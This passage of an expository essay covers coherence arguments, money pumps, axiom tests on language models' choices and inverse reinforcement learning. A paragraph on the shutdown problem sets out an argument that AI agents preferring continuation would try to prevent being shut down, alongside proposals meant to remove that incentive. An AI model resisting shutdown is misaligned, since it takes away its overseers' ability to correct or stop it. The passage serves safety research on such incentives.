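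With two states and two purchases, SARSEU can't distinguish ordinary expected utility from one kind of pessimism. Echenique and Saito prove that the purchases fit an agent that evaluates each bundle by the worst belief in a fixed set exactly when they fit an ordinary expected utility maximizer. With more purchases, some choices fit only the pessimistic agent.

Requiring utility to be concave rules out additional choices here, unlike in Afriat's theorem. In another of Echenique and Saito's examples, an agent buys (1, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (10, 1) at prices (1.1, 2). These choices violate SARSEU, but they fit an expected utility maximizer that values money between 9 and 10 twice as much as other money. An agent may therefore violate SARSEU only because it likes some risks.

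Echenique, Imai and Saito, in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, found that most of their human subjects chose consistently with some utility function. The subjects responded to prices in the direction that subjective expected utility predicts, but not strongly enough to fit that stricter model. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) measures such gaps by computing the CCEI for narrower and narrower families of utility functions, so that each drop in the index shows how much worse the choices fit when one more requirement is added.

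### Does exploitation force expected utility?

None of these theorems implies that a capable agent will satisfy the axioms. The usual argument that it will satisfy them relies on money pumps, which are sequences of trades that an agent accepts one at a time but that together leave it worse off. Suppose an agent prefers painting A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays a penny each time it trades for a painting it prefers. After three trades it has its original painting back and has lost three pennies.

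Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues from such examples that an agent whose choices don't fit consistent probabilities and utilities will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one that does worse than some available alternative by the agent's own standards. Strong optimization should remove such strategies, so a highly capable agent should look to us like an expected utility maximizer.

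The argument assumes that the agent cares about paintings and pennies, not about the trading itself. AI researcher Rohin Shah challenged this assumption. Every policy fits some utility function over whole runs, so an agent that trades in circles may simply like doing so, in which case it has lost nothing. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarizes his objection as the claim that coherence does not imply that an agent pursues goals. The objection works only if utility is unrestricted. If utility can depend only on what the agent ends up holding, the circular trader is making a mistake.

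Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's point but argues that coherence still exerts pressure, because an agent that keeps losing things it wants has a reason to change. This claim is more modest and more plausible, but it assumes the agent already wants those things. In a trained system, the pressure comes from the score, so it does little to prevent losing trades that rarely come up. Becoming more coherent also has drawbacks. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), exact expected utility maximization is intractable, and the philosopher Adam Bales has argued that behaving like a maximizer can take a lot of resources and bring only limited benefits.

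Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows that agents must either maximize expected utility or risk pursuing dominated strategies. The theorems people cite, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, are representation theorems that assume completeness.

An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent has no preference between a painting and a violin, but prefers the painting to the same painting with a small scratch. If it were indifferent between the painting and the violin, it would have to prefer the violin to the scratched painting. If its preferences are incomplete here, it may have no preference between the violin and the scratched painting either. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) describes how to represent such an agent by a set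 of expected utilities. The agent prefers one option to another only when every member of the set ranks the first higher.

There is a money pump for this agent too. Its preferences permit it to swap A for the violin and then the violin for the scratched painting, which leaves it with a scratched painting when it could have kept a perfect one. But it can avoid this by never accepting something worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up A, it refuses the scratched painting. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Petersen (2023) has formalized a choice rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps in general. This weakens the case for the other axioms as well as for completeness, because in the most extensive defence of them, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson first argues for completeness and then uses it to argue for transitivity,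 continuity and independence.

Defenders of coherence answer that agents with gaps in their preferences still do badly. If an agent trades only when it strictly prefers what it is offered, it may refuse to swap the scratched painting for a violin, even though it could then swap the violin for the perfect painting. It would do better to commit to a plan in advance, and its choices would then look like those of an agent with complete preferences. The rule about rejected options avoids the loss without such a commitment, because it permits both swaps. So the pump argument for completeness assumes that the agent ignores its past choices, while Thornley's defence assumes that it remembers them. A memoryless policy cannot use that rule unless its current observation shows what it turned down.

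A second answer is that completeness is automatic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that if preference just means choice, and the agent must choose something, it always reveals a preference. But the gap can still show up in behaviour. Over several fresh choices, the agent may take the violin over the perfect painting and the scratched painting over the violin, while always taking the perfect painting over the scratched one. That is a cycle with a strict step, so no utility function over the three objects fits. Someone who treats preferences as attitudes can see this as a gap in the agent's preferences, but judged by choices alone it violates transitivity. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, observe that incomplete preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life and argue for revising decision theory to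 accommodate them.

Part of the interest in dropping axioms comes from concern about whether people could shut down an AI system. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes Thornley's 2024 argument that, under six assumptions, agents act on their preferences between the likely results of being shut down and of continuing, so many would try to prevent shutdown. An agent with no preference between the two would have less reason to interfere. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes dropping continuity as well, by giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other task. Assigning a single number to each outcome cannot represent this priority, because no chance of success at the task, however high, would make up for any chance of disobeying. But an agent that compares obedience first and task success second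 still has a complete and transitive ranking, and if it plans ahead, no series of trades can lead it to a result it ranks below its starting point.

Independence is the axiom that distinguishes expected utility from other ways of ranking lotteries, and the simplest money pump against agents that violate it depends on how they plan. Many people prefer a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. This violates independence, since each option in the second pair is a 25% chance of its counterpart in the first. Suppose such an agent holds the 25% chance of 3,000 and pays a penny to exchange it for the 20% chance of 4,000, which is settled in two draws. If the first draw succeeds, as it does a quarter of the time, the agent holds an 80% chance of 4,000 and pays another penny to swap it for a certain 3,000. The two trades leave the agent with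 the same 25% chance of 3,000 it started with, but it has paid one penny if the first draw fails and two if it succeeds.

An agent that foresees the second swap avoids the pump by refusing the first, but it gives up the 20% chance of 4,000 that it ranked higher. An agent that chooses a whole policy at the start can get that chance by paying one penny and refusing the second swap. Its strategy is not dominated, although after a successful first draw it refuses a trade that it would have accepted if offered on its own. So this pump works only on an agent that neither looks ahead nor keeps to its plan. Training that scores whole policies can produce an agent that keeps to its plan. The policy that maximizes entropy over rooms violates independence, because a coin toss between two rooms scores higher under its objective than either room. It loses nothing by this, because it fixes the probabilities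 in advance and does not reconsider them after the coin lands.

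## Whether the choices of trained models fit

Most tests of language models check the axioms with many short questions, each with two options and a one-letter answer. Recent models' choices contain almost no cycles. They do much worse when the tester swaps the order of the options, adds a third option that nobody should want, or varies the outcomes in small steps.

### Softmax as random utility

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score $u_i$, the logit, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and draws the next token with probability

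$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how random the draw is. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this softmax rule is exactly a random utility model, which economists use for choices that vary from one occasion to the next. The logit $u_i$ is the utility of token $i$, and the noise added to it has a Gumbel distribution with scale $\tau$, as in the softmax reading of KL penalties. Economists usually have to estimate $u_i$ from choices, but anyone can read it directly from a model with public weights.

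Softmax choice probabilities don't show that a model has stable preferences, because any set of positive probabilities can be written in that form by setting $u_i = \tau\log P(i)$. At $\tau = 1$, a model that answers A 95% of the time and B otherwise, whatever the letters stand for, maximizes a random utility that is on average 2.9 higher for the letter A. The logits also depend on the whole prompt, so the model may have a new utility function for every question. Within one prompt, ranking the options by logit is always transitive, because logits are real numbers. The model's answers can fail a test of utility maximization only if the same utilities have to explain its answers to different prompts.

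Buchanan and Foster ran such tests on twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and open models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. The models answered without reasoning first. Each prompt described two or three investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, and the model replied with a letter. A perfect score on each test is 1.

| Property | What a model must do to pass | Prompts per open model | Range of scores |
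|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the letters on offer | 7,786 | 0.76 to 1 |
| Reflexivity | Treat two copies of the same portfolio alike | 170 | 0 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with more return and less risk | 680 | 1 |
| Transitivity | Rank three portfolios without a cycle | 1,080 | 0.86 to 1 |
| Continuity | Reach indifference on the way from a worse portfolio to a better one | 660 | 1 |
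| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins them | 930 | 0.12 to 0.92 |

Eleven of the twelve models scored at least 0.957 on transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 scored 0.000 on reflexivity. Each almost always picked the same letter when both letters stood for the same portfolio. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because the client gets the same portfolio either way.

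But their transitivity score leaves this bias out, because they asked each question in both orders and averaged the results, which cancels any preference for a letter. Suppose portfolios X, Y and Z have utilities 3, 2 and 1, and the option listed first gets a bonus of 3. If Y comes first against X, Z first against Y, and X first against Z, the model picks the first option each time, and its choices form a cycle. After averaging, the model still gets a perfect transitivity score. Buchanan and Foster found that the bias matters only when the options are nearly identical, so a real cycle of this kind should involve small differences in value.

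The results for irrelevant alternatives are harder to dismiss. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means that adding an obviously worse third portfolio changes the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15. A change in the odds reverses the model's favourite only if the model was close to indifferent, so its ranking is much more stable than the strength of its preference. But if the model samples its answers, the odds determine how often it picks each portfolio.

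Buchanan and Foster also fitted the utility $\mu - \beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$, where $\mu$ is the expected return and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, both in percent. It explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' logits. Every model was risk-averse, with $\beta$ between 0.003 and 0.011. This range is wide enough to change which portfolio a model chooses. An agent with $\beta$ below 0.005 prefers an expected return of 15% with a standard deviation of 40% to an expected return of 8% with a standard deviation of 20%, so Qwen 3 (8B) would choose the riskier portfolio and Ministral 3 would not. These estimates assume that the models treat the stated risks as accurate.

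### A utility function for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to compare pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They put each question in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then gave every outcome a normally distributed utility with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, which makes the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$

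$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

In the largest models, preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time. Random answers would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns among three outcomes are cycles. In larger models, the fitted utilities predicted new choices better, and the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

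Utilities also fit the choices of more recent models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. But the paper is mainly about a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

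A low rate of cycles doesn't protect a model from someone who looks for them. A list of 500 outcomes contains about 20.7 million triples, so a rate of 1% would leave some 200,000 cycles. The method used by Mazeika and colleagues also hides some inconsistency. It averages the choices over both orders of each pair, so a model that always answers A picks each outcome half the time, and the fit records it as indifferent. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that they treat the inconsistencies that remain as random variation.

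In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether these preferences extend to new outcomes. They took 100 outcomes from the same list and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, which gave 100 ladders of seven rungs. Models then compared every rung with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. If a model's values are coherent, a higher rung should win at least as often as a lower one against the same rival. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-rung sequences met this condition. Yet when the models compared two rungs of the same ladder with each other, they chose the better one 97% of the time.

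Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherence grows with scale, but Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern across 16 model configurations. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 41% to 59% and the smallest version's from 25% to 58%, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 80% to 71%.

The main measure is rather coarse. A whole sequence fails if the win rate dips even slightly once, while a model that ignores the rungs completely passes because its win rate stays flat. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best score at 80%, also had notably flat win rates.

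A dip can also be coherent under the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. Suppose a lower rung has a mean utility of 1 and no variance, a higher rung has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 1, and the rival has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The lower rung beats the rival 84% of the time and the higher rung only 80%, although the higher rung beats the lower one 58% of the time. So the ladders don't refute the claim that one fitted utility function predicts most choices, but they do count against the stronger claim that trained models have a stable scale of values on which slightly better outcomes reliably beat the same rival more often.

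People also use language models to estimate someone else's utility function. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such estimates agree with one another. If a model estimates that a person would pay 10 for a mug and 16 for an umbrella, it should also estimate that they would pay 6 to exchange the mug for the umbrella. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the estimates. This inconsistency is in how the model represents a person's preferences, and doesn't show what the model would choose for itself.

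### Axioms and exploitation

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested models on each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. For completeness, a model had to choose between two options, such as 100 dollars today and 105 tomorrow, and make the same choice when their order was swapped. For transitivity, it compared three options in pairs, such as a lie that saves a life, a truth that leads to a death and a silence that leads to a death. For continuity, it chose between a sure 20 dollars and a gamble between 30 and 10, as the chance of winning 30 rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. It passed if it switched to the gamble once and never switched back. For independence, the researchers mixed the same third lottery into both options and checked whether the model's preference stayed the same.

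Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often than models that didn't. But in the continuity and independence tests, the prompt told the model to maximize its monetary gain. Given that goal, the right answer is to switch at 50%, and a model that answers otherwise has made an arithmetic error or ignored its instructions. These two tests reveal little about what the model prefers when nobody gives it a goal.

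Without that instruction, the reasoning models mostly still maximized expected money, but they deviated when the probabilities were unknown. Most models nearly always preferred to bet on an urn with equal numbers of winning and losing balls over an urn with an unknown mixture. Tak and colleagues call this ambiguity aversion, which expected utility theory rules out. But the winning colour was always red, so an expected utility maximizer who believed that fewer than half the balls in the unknown urn were red would make the same choice. To exclude that belief, a tester would have to offer the bet on the other colour as well.

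Qwen3 (4B)'s buying and selling prices were a clearer violation. People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay to get it, but the model did the reverse. On average, it would pay up to $7.89 for small objects such as mugs and notebooks and sell them for as little as $5.17. A trader who sold it an object at the first price and bought it back at the second would make $2.72 each time.

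Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) showed that such exploitation works in general. According to Andrews, they built Dutch books against models with incoherent probabilities and money pumps against models with intransitive preferences, and found that correcting the models' outputs afterwards could reduce the problem. Andrews also cites Paleka and colleagues (2025), who found that models' forecasts of logically related events left substantial opportunities for arbitrage, even when the models reasoned at length. The more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

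### Easy tests and missing ones

The best-known early result now looks less impressive. Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods, in tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average score on Afriat's efficiency index was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than human subjects scored in comparable experiments.

Tests with two-good budgets are easy to pass, however, as Andrews points out. Suppose an agent has 10 to spend at prices (2, 1) and again at prices (1, 2), and picks a random point on each budget line. It violates GARP only if both choices fall on the third of the line that it could also have afforded at the other prices, which happens one time in nine. Random agents are more likely to fail when there are more budgets, but a high score can still come from a habit rather than a preference. An agent that spends half its money on each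 good, whatever the goods are, passes every GARP test because its purchases maximize the product of the two quantities.

The most important test for redescriptions is Echenique and Saito's, which checks whether choices fit a single belief and utility function. Andrews found no study that applies this test, or anything like it, to language models. In the nearest work he found, Yamin and colleagues (2026) asked models for probabilities and then checked whether these accounted for the models' decisions. The probabilities often did not, so a redescription that uses a model's stated beliefs may get its choices wrong.

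### Image classifiers and costly attention

Training assigns a value to each kind of correct answer and error an image classifier can make, although the network doesn't state preferences. Economists have asked whether such a network acts like a person who decides how carefully to look before choosing. In their models, the agent chooses how to learn about the image, which may lower its utility, and then makes the best choice given what it has learned.

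Let $G_i(\pi_j)$ be the best expected payoff available under payoff rule $i$ to an agent that has learned in the way $\pi_j$ that it selects under rule $j$. If the agent can freely use any way of learning within its capacity, it should always pick the best one, so $G_1(\pi_1) \ge G_1(\pi_2)$ and $G_2(\pi_2) \ge G_2(\pi_1)$. If learning has a cost $K(\pi)$, each inequality needs only to hold after subtracting the costs. Adding the two cancels the costs and leaves

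$$G_1(\pi_1)+G_2(\pi_2) \ge G_1(\pi_2)+G_2(\pi_1).$$

Suppose a network earns 0.80 under the first rule and 0.90 under the second. If it had used what it learned under each rule for the other, it would have earned 0.82 under the first and 0.70 under the second. It fails the capacity test because 0.80 is less than 0.82, but it passes the cost test because its actual total of 1.70 is more than the 1.52 it would have earned with the swap.

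Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and varied the loss function. The results departed systematically from the capacity model but fitted the model in which learning is costly. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) reached a similar conclusion with 200 networks of five architectures, and used the fitted model to predict how well networks would classify images after training with other parameters.

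The attention cost stands for whatever makes some things harder for training to find, since the network doesn't literally incur one. We can choose this cost to fit the network's behavior, much as we can choose which beliefs to attribute to it. The redescription can still fail the tests, because a single cost function has to fit the network's choices under every loss function the experimenters try.

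### Prompts, personas and long tasks

A model may endorse a principle and then choose against it. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) paired each of 23 general questions, such as whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, with concrete choices. For example, the model had to fill in "he" or "she" after "The nurse walked into the room". Gu and colleagues compared how often each model favoured a principle in general with how often it followed the principle in the concrete cases. The two rates differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

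A model can have stable preferences and still answer a general question differently from its concrete version. For example, one general question was whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner, while the concrete version had the model choose a partner itself. Another question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life for five. The number of lives was then varied, and that number ought to matter to a utility maximizer. The comparison shows that a model's general statements predict its choices poorly, but the choices could still fit a utility function. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites related work in which apparent consistency depended strongly on how the researchers asked.

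The persona in a prompt can also change a model's choices. Andrews cites a study by Wen (2025) in which telling a model that it was an economist or a biotechnology expert made its purchases substantially less consistent with GARP. Tak and colleagues found that models stopped gambling altogether when prompted to express even mild fear. If the persona counts as part of the situation, one utility function can still cover everything the model does, but that function can then assign different preferences to each new persona. In practice, a redescription applies to a model together with its prompt, and testers should vary the prompt before they attribute a preference to the model alone.

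It is also unclear how well isolated choices predict the behavior of agents on long tasks. Buchanan and Foster, like most testers, started a new session for each question, so the model couldn't see its earlier answers. Gu and colleagues warn that within one conversation a model often adjusts its answers to fit what it has already said. An agent that can see its whole history may therefore be more coherent than these tests suggest. But it also has far more opportunities to choose inconsistently, and if other people can choose the offers it receives, they will look for the rare cycles in its preferences.

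Long tasks also involve choices that an agent's preferences over things like parrots or portfolios don't determine. An agent that fixes software, for example, has to choose which file to open or whether to run a test again. A tester would have to change what the agent believes about the results of its work and see whether its actions change accordingly, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about graders.

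### Training on axiom violations

Andrews proposes using the representation theorems to train models as well as to test them. A program generates betting problems or budgets, the model answers, and the program computes how badly the answers violate the axioms. The size of the violation can serve as a penalty in training. This penalty depends only on how consistent the model's answers are with one another, so nobody has to supply correct answers. Andrews suggests three penalties, including the largest guaranteed profit from a Dutch book for stated probabilities and one minus Afriat's efficiency index for purchases.

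The third penalty is new and covers bets. Andrews weakens Echenique and Saito's axiom by counting one payoff as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by a fraction $e$. He defines $E$ as the highest $e$ at which the choices satisfy the weakened axiom, and uses $1-E$ as the penalty. An agent that bought payoffs (2, 1) at prices (3, 2) and (3, 4) at prices (1, 1) failed the original axiom. The violation depends on 2 being larger than 1 and on 4 being larger than 3. At $e = 0.75$ the second comparison no longer counts, because three quarters of 4 is 3, so $E$ is 0.75 and the penalty is 0.25. Andrews proves that the penalty is zero exactly when the axiom holds, which is not true of the penalty based on Afriat's index.

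He recommends giving the model each problem in several wordings and counting any disagreement between its answers as a violation, which would address the order effects. Each batch should keep to one persona, since different personas, such as a cautious pensioner and a venture capitalist, may reasonably make different bets. A second model could search for problems that the first gets wrong.

There is some evidence that training can improve coherence. Andrews cites a study by Chandak and colleagues (2025) in which rewarding accurate forecasts also reduced arbitrage between them, although nobody had trained for that. Training only on a penalty for incoherence could teach a model to spend half its money on each good and ignore what the goods are for, because that rule has a penalty of zero on every budget. Full expected utility may also be the wrong standard, because it forbids preferring known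 risks to unknown ones, a preference some people would want in a cautious system.

Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom with terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function, so developers would still need other ways to train and evaluate it. In their last experiment, Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two attitudes to risk, one almost neutral and one with a $\beta$ of 0.0045, and the models' choices matched the targets closely. Both attitudes are coherent, so a penalty on axiom violations gives no reason to prefer one to the other, even if the almost neutral one would horrify a client.

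## Recovering a reward function when the dynamics are known

Coherent choices can serve very different goals, so an observer has to infer an agent's goal from what the agent does. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. The observer knows the policy and the dynamics, assumes the agent knows the dynamics too, and looks for a reward function that would lead to that policy.

A recovered reward function is more useful than a copy of the policy only if circumstances change. In Rawat and Rust's example, Denmark has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past sales are a poor guide to what buyers would do under a lower tax. Economists estimated car owners' preferences under the old tax and used them to simulate other rates. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application, researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million Google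 Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

### Tasks that no reward expresses

If a policy depends only on the current state, a reward of 1 for each action it prescribes and 0 for any other makes it optimal. It is harder to find a reward under which several given policies are best and all others are worse. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs of a fixed length. For each kind, they found tasks that no reward on states and actions can express.

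A simple example has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. If both acceptable policies are optimal and each visits both states, then both actions must be best in both states, so the two policies that repeat one action everywhere are also optimal. For the same reason, no reward expresses the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Such a reward would have to make four policies optimal (always left, right, up or down) without also making mixtures of them optimal.

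It sometimes helps to require only that the acceptable policies score higher than the rest, not that they tie for best. If three of the four policies in the example are acceptable and the fourth takes the second action in both states, we can give the second action a lower reward. But the weaker requirement doesn't help with the original task if the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. A policy's score is then one number for its action in the first state plus another for its action in the second. The scores of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than both of the others.

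Abel and colleagues show how to decide in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists and construct one if it does. Their linear program for sets of policies compares each acceptable policy only with policies that differ from it in a single action. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them.

These results don't prevent us from redescribing a trained system, which has only one policy. They matter if we want the same reward to account for how its designers would rank the alternatives.

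Several reward functions together can express more than a single one can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that they can characterize any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. In the two-state task, for example, one reward could count uses of the first action and another could count uses of the second, and an acceptable policy would have to earn some of each.

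Tasks can also be specified in linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe events such as eventually reaching a state. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that this logic can express some rankings of policies that no ordinary reward can. But when the environment and the policies are deterministic, a formula only divides policies into those that satisfy it and those that don't, so it can't rank three policies first, second and third, which a reward can do.

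### When a goal has a reward

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of some reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what this requires. They start from preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories, rather than over policies.

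If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, they rank options by the expected value of some utility function $u$ on histories. We can then define the reward for each step as the resulting change in $u$. But this reward may depend on the entire history. To get a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

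Let $t$ be a single step, and let $t\cdot A$ be the history $A$ with that step added at the front. The axiom requires that for every step there is a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A,$$

where $\sim$ means that the agent is indifferent between the two lotteries. In terms of utility, this means that $u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)]$. An earlier step can therefore weaken a preference between two continuations, but it can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold exactly when there is a reward $r$ with

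$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

They have also formalized the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

The two-state task violates the fifth axiom because the better continuation depends on which action was taken in the first state. After the first action, the second action is the better continuation, but after the second action, the first is better.

Goals with hard limits violate the older axioms. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as it can with at most one collision a day on average. Plan A brings 10 deliveries and 1 collision a day, plan B brings 30 and 2, and staying parked brings neither. Plan A is better than plan B, which exceeds the limit. But if the robot stays parked every other day, B brings an average of 15 deliveries and 1 collision, which is within the limit and beats the 5 deliveries from A. Mixing each plan with staying parked reverses their order,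 which violates independence. A reward of 1 per delivery minus 15 per collision still makes the best policy, alternating between B and staying parked, optimal. However, it also makes following B every day optimal, even though that exceeds the limit.

When the axioms hold, the reward is unique up to scale. This is possible because the preferences cover histories that stop at any point, including histories the environment would never produce, so they provide far more information than a policy does.

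### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose first that the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a vector $R$ with one entry per state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and $P_a$ the matrix for always taking action $a$. As Oh sets out in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to a better expected value in any state, that is, when $P_\pi V \ge P_a V$ for every $a$. Since the values are $V=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$, this gives

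$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0 \quad\text{for every action } a,$$

with one inequality per state.

As before, only a constant reward on the pump's condition fits the sensible controller, which runs a sound pump and repairs a worn one.

If the reward may also depend on the action, the inequalities are still linear, but more reward functions satisfy them. Suppose we know that running a sound pump earns 4 and running a worn one earns 0, and we want to infer the cost of a repair from the sensible controller's behaviour. The controller would act the same way with any repair cost up to 2.67 or any repair bonus up to 4.

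A reward of zero always satisfies the inequalities. If two rewards satisfy them, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. Ng and Russell therefore choose, among the rewards that satisfy the inequalities, the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This usually gives a sensible answer, but the agent's behaviour doesn't show that its reward has this property.

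### Rewards behind a policy that randomizes

Most trained policies randomize, and their probabilities contain information that a deterministic policy lacks. The usual model gives the agent a bonus for the entropy of its choice at each step, so that it maximizes

$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus. Economists reach the same policy with Gumbel noise in the rewards instead of the bonus. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that no data on states and actions can distinguish the two models when their scales match.

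The optimal policy is

$$\pi(a|s)=\exp\Big(\tfrac1\lambda\big[r(s,a)+\gamma E[V(s')|s,a]-V(s)\big]\Big),$$

where $V(s)$ is the value, including future entropy bonuses, that makes the probabilities in each state sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma E[V(s')|s,a].$$

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except $V$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that $V$ can be any function of the state. If we define $r$ using any function $v$ in place of $V$, then $r(s,a)+\gamma E[v(s')|s,a]$ equals $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)$. Dividing this expression by $\lambda$, exponentiating and summing over actions gives $e^{v(s)/\lambda}$, because the probabilities sum to 1. So $v$ satisfies the equation that defines the value function of an agent with reward $r$. That equation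 has only one solution, so the agent's value function is $v$ and its policy is $\pi$.

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find, but the policy contains only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, so one number per state is left undetermined.

Setting $v=0$ shows that the log-policy, $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$, is a valid reward. With $\lambda=1$, a controller that runs a sound pump 90% of the time gets −0.11 for running it and −2.30 for repairing it. Under this reward, every state has a value of 0 to an agent that acts optimally, so future value doesn't affect its choice of action. This reward is the counterpart of the utility that assigns 1 to following the policy, and it adds nothing to a record of what the agent does. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) make this precise in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by proving that a standard form of inverse reinforcement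 learning is equivalent to fitting a policy directly to the data if it searches over rewards of this kind.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that the log-policy still correctly measures how much better one policy is than another by the agent's own reward, in units of $\lambda$. This works because the discounted sum of the unknown terms $v(s_t)-\gamma v(s_{t+1})$ along a run is $v(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state and is the same for every policy.

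### When shaping changes the prediction

Adding $\gamma E[\Phi(s')|s,a]-\Phi(s)$ to a reward is called potential shaping, and $\Phi$ is the potential. The free function $v$ above is a potential with its sign reversed. Shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal as long as the dynamics stay the same, but it can change them greatly if the dynamics change.

Suppose an agent starts in a state where going left leads to room L and going right leads to room R. It then acts once in the room, and the run ends. Acting in R earns a reward of 1, every other action earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Shaping this reward with a potential of −10 for L and 0 everywhere else changes the reward for going left to $0.9\cdot(-10)=-9$ and the reward for acting in L to 10.

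| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Going left | 0 | −9 |
| Going right | 0 | 0 |
| Acting in L | 0 | 10 |
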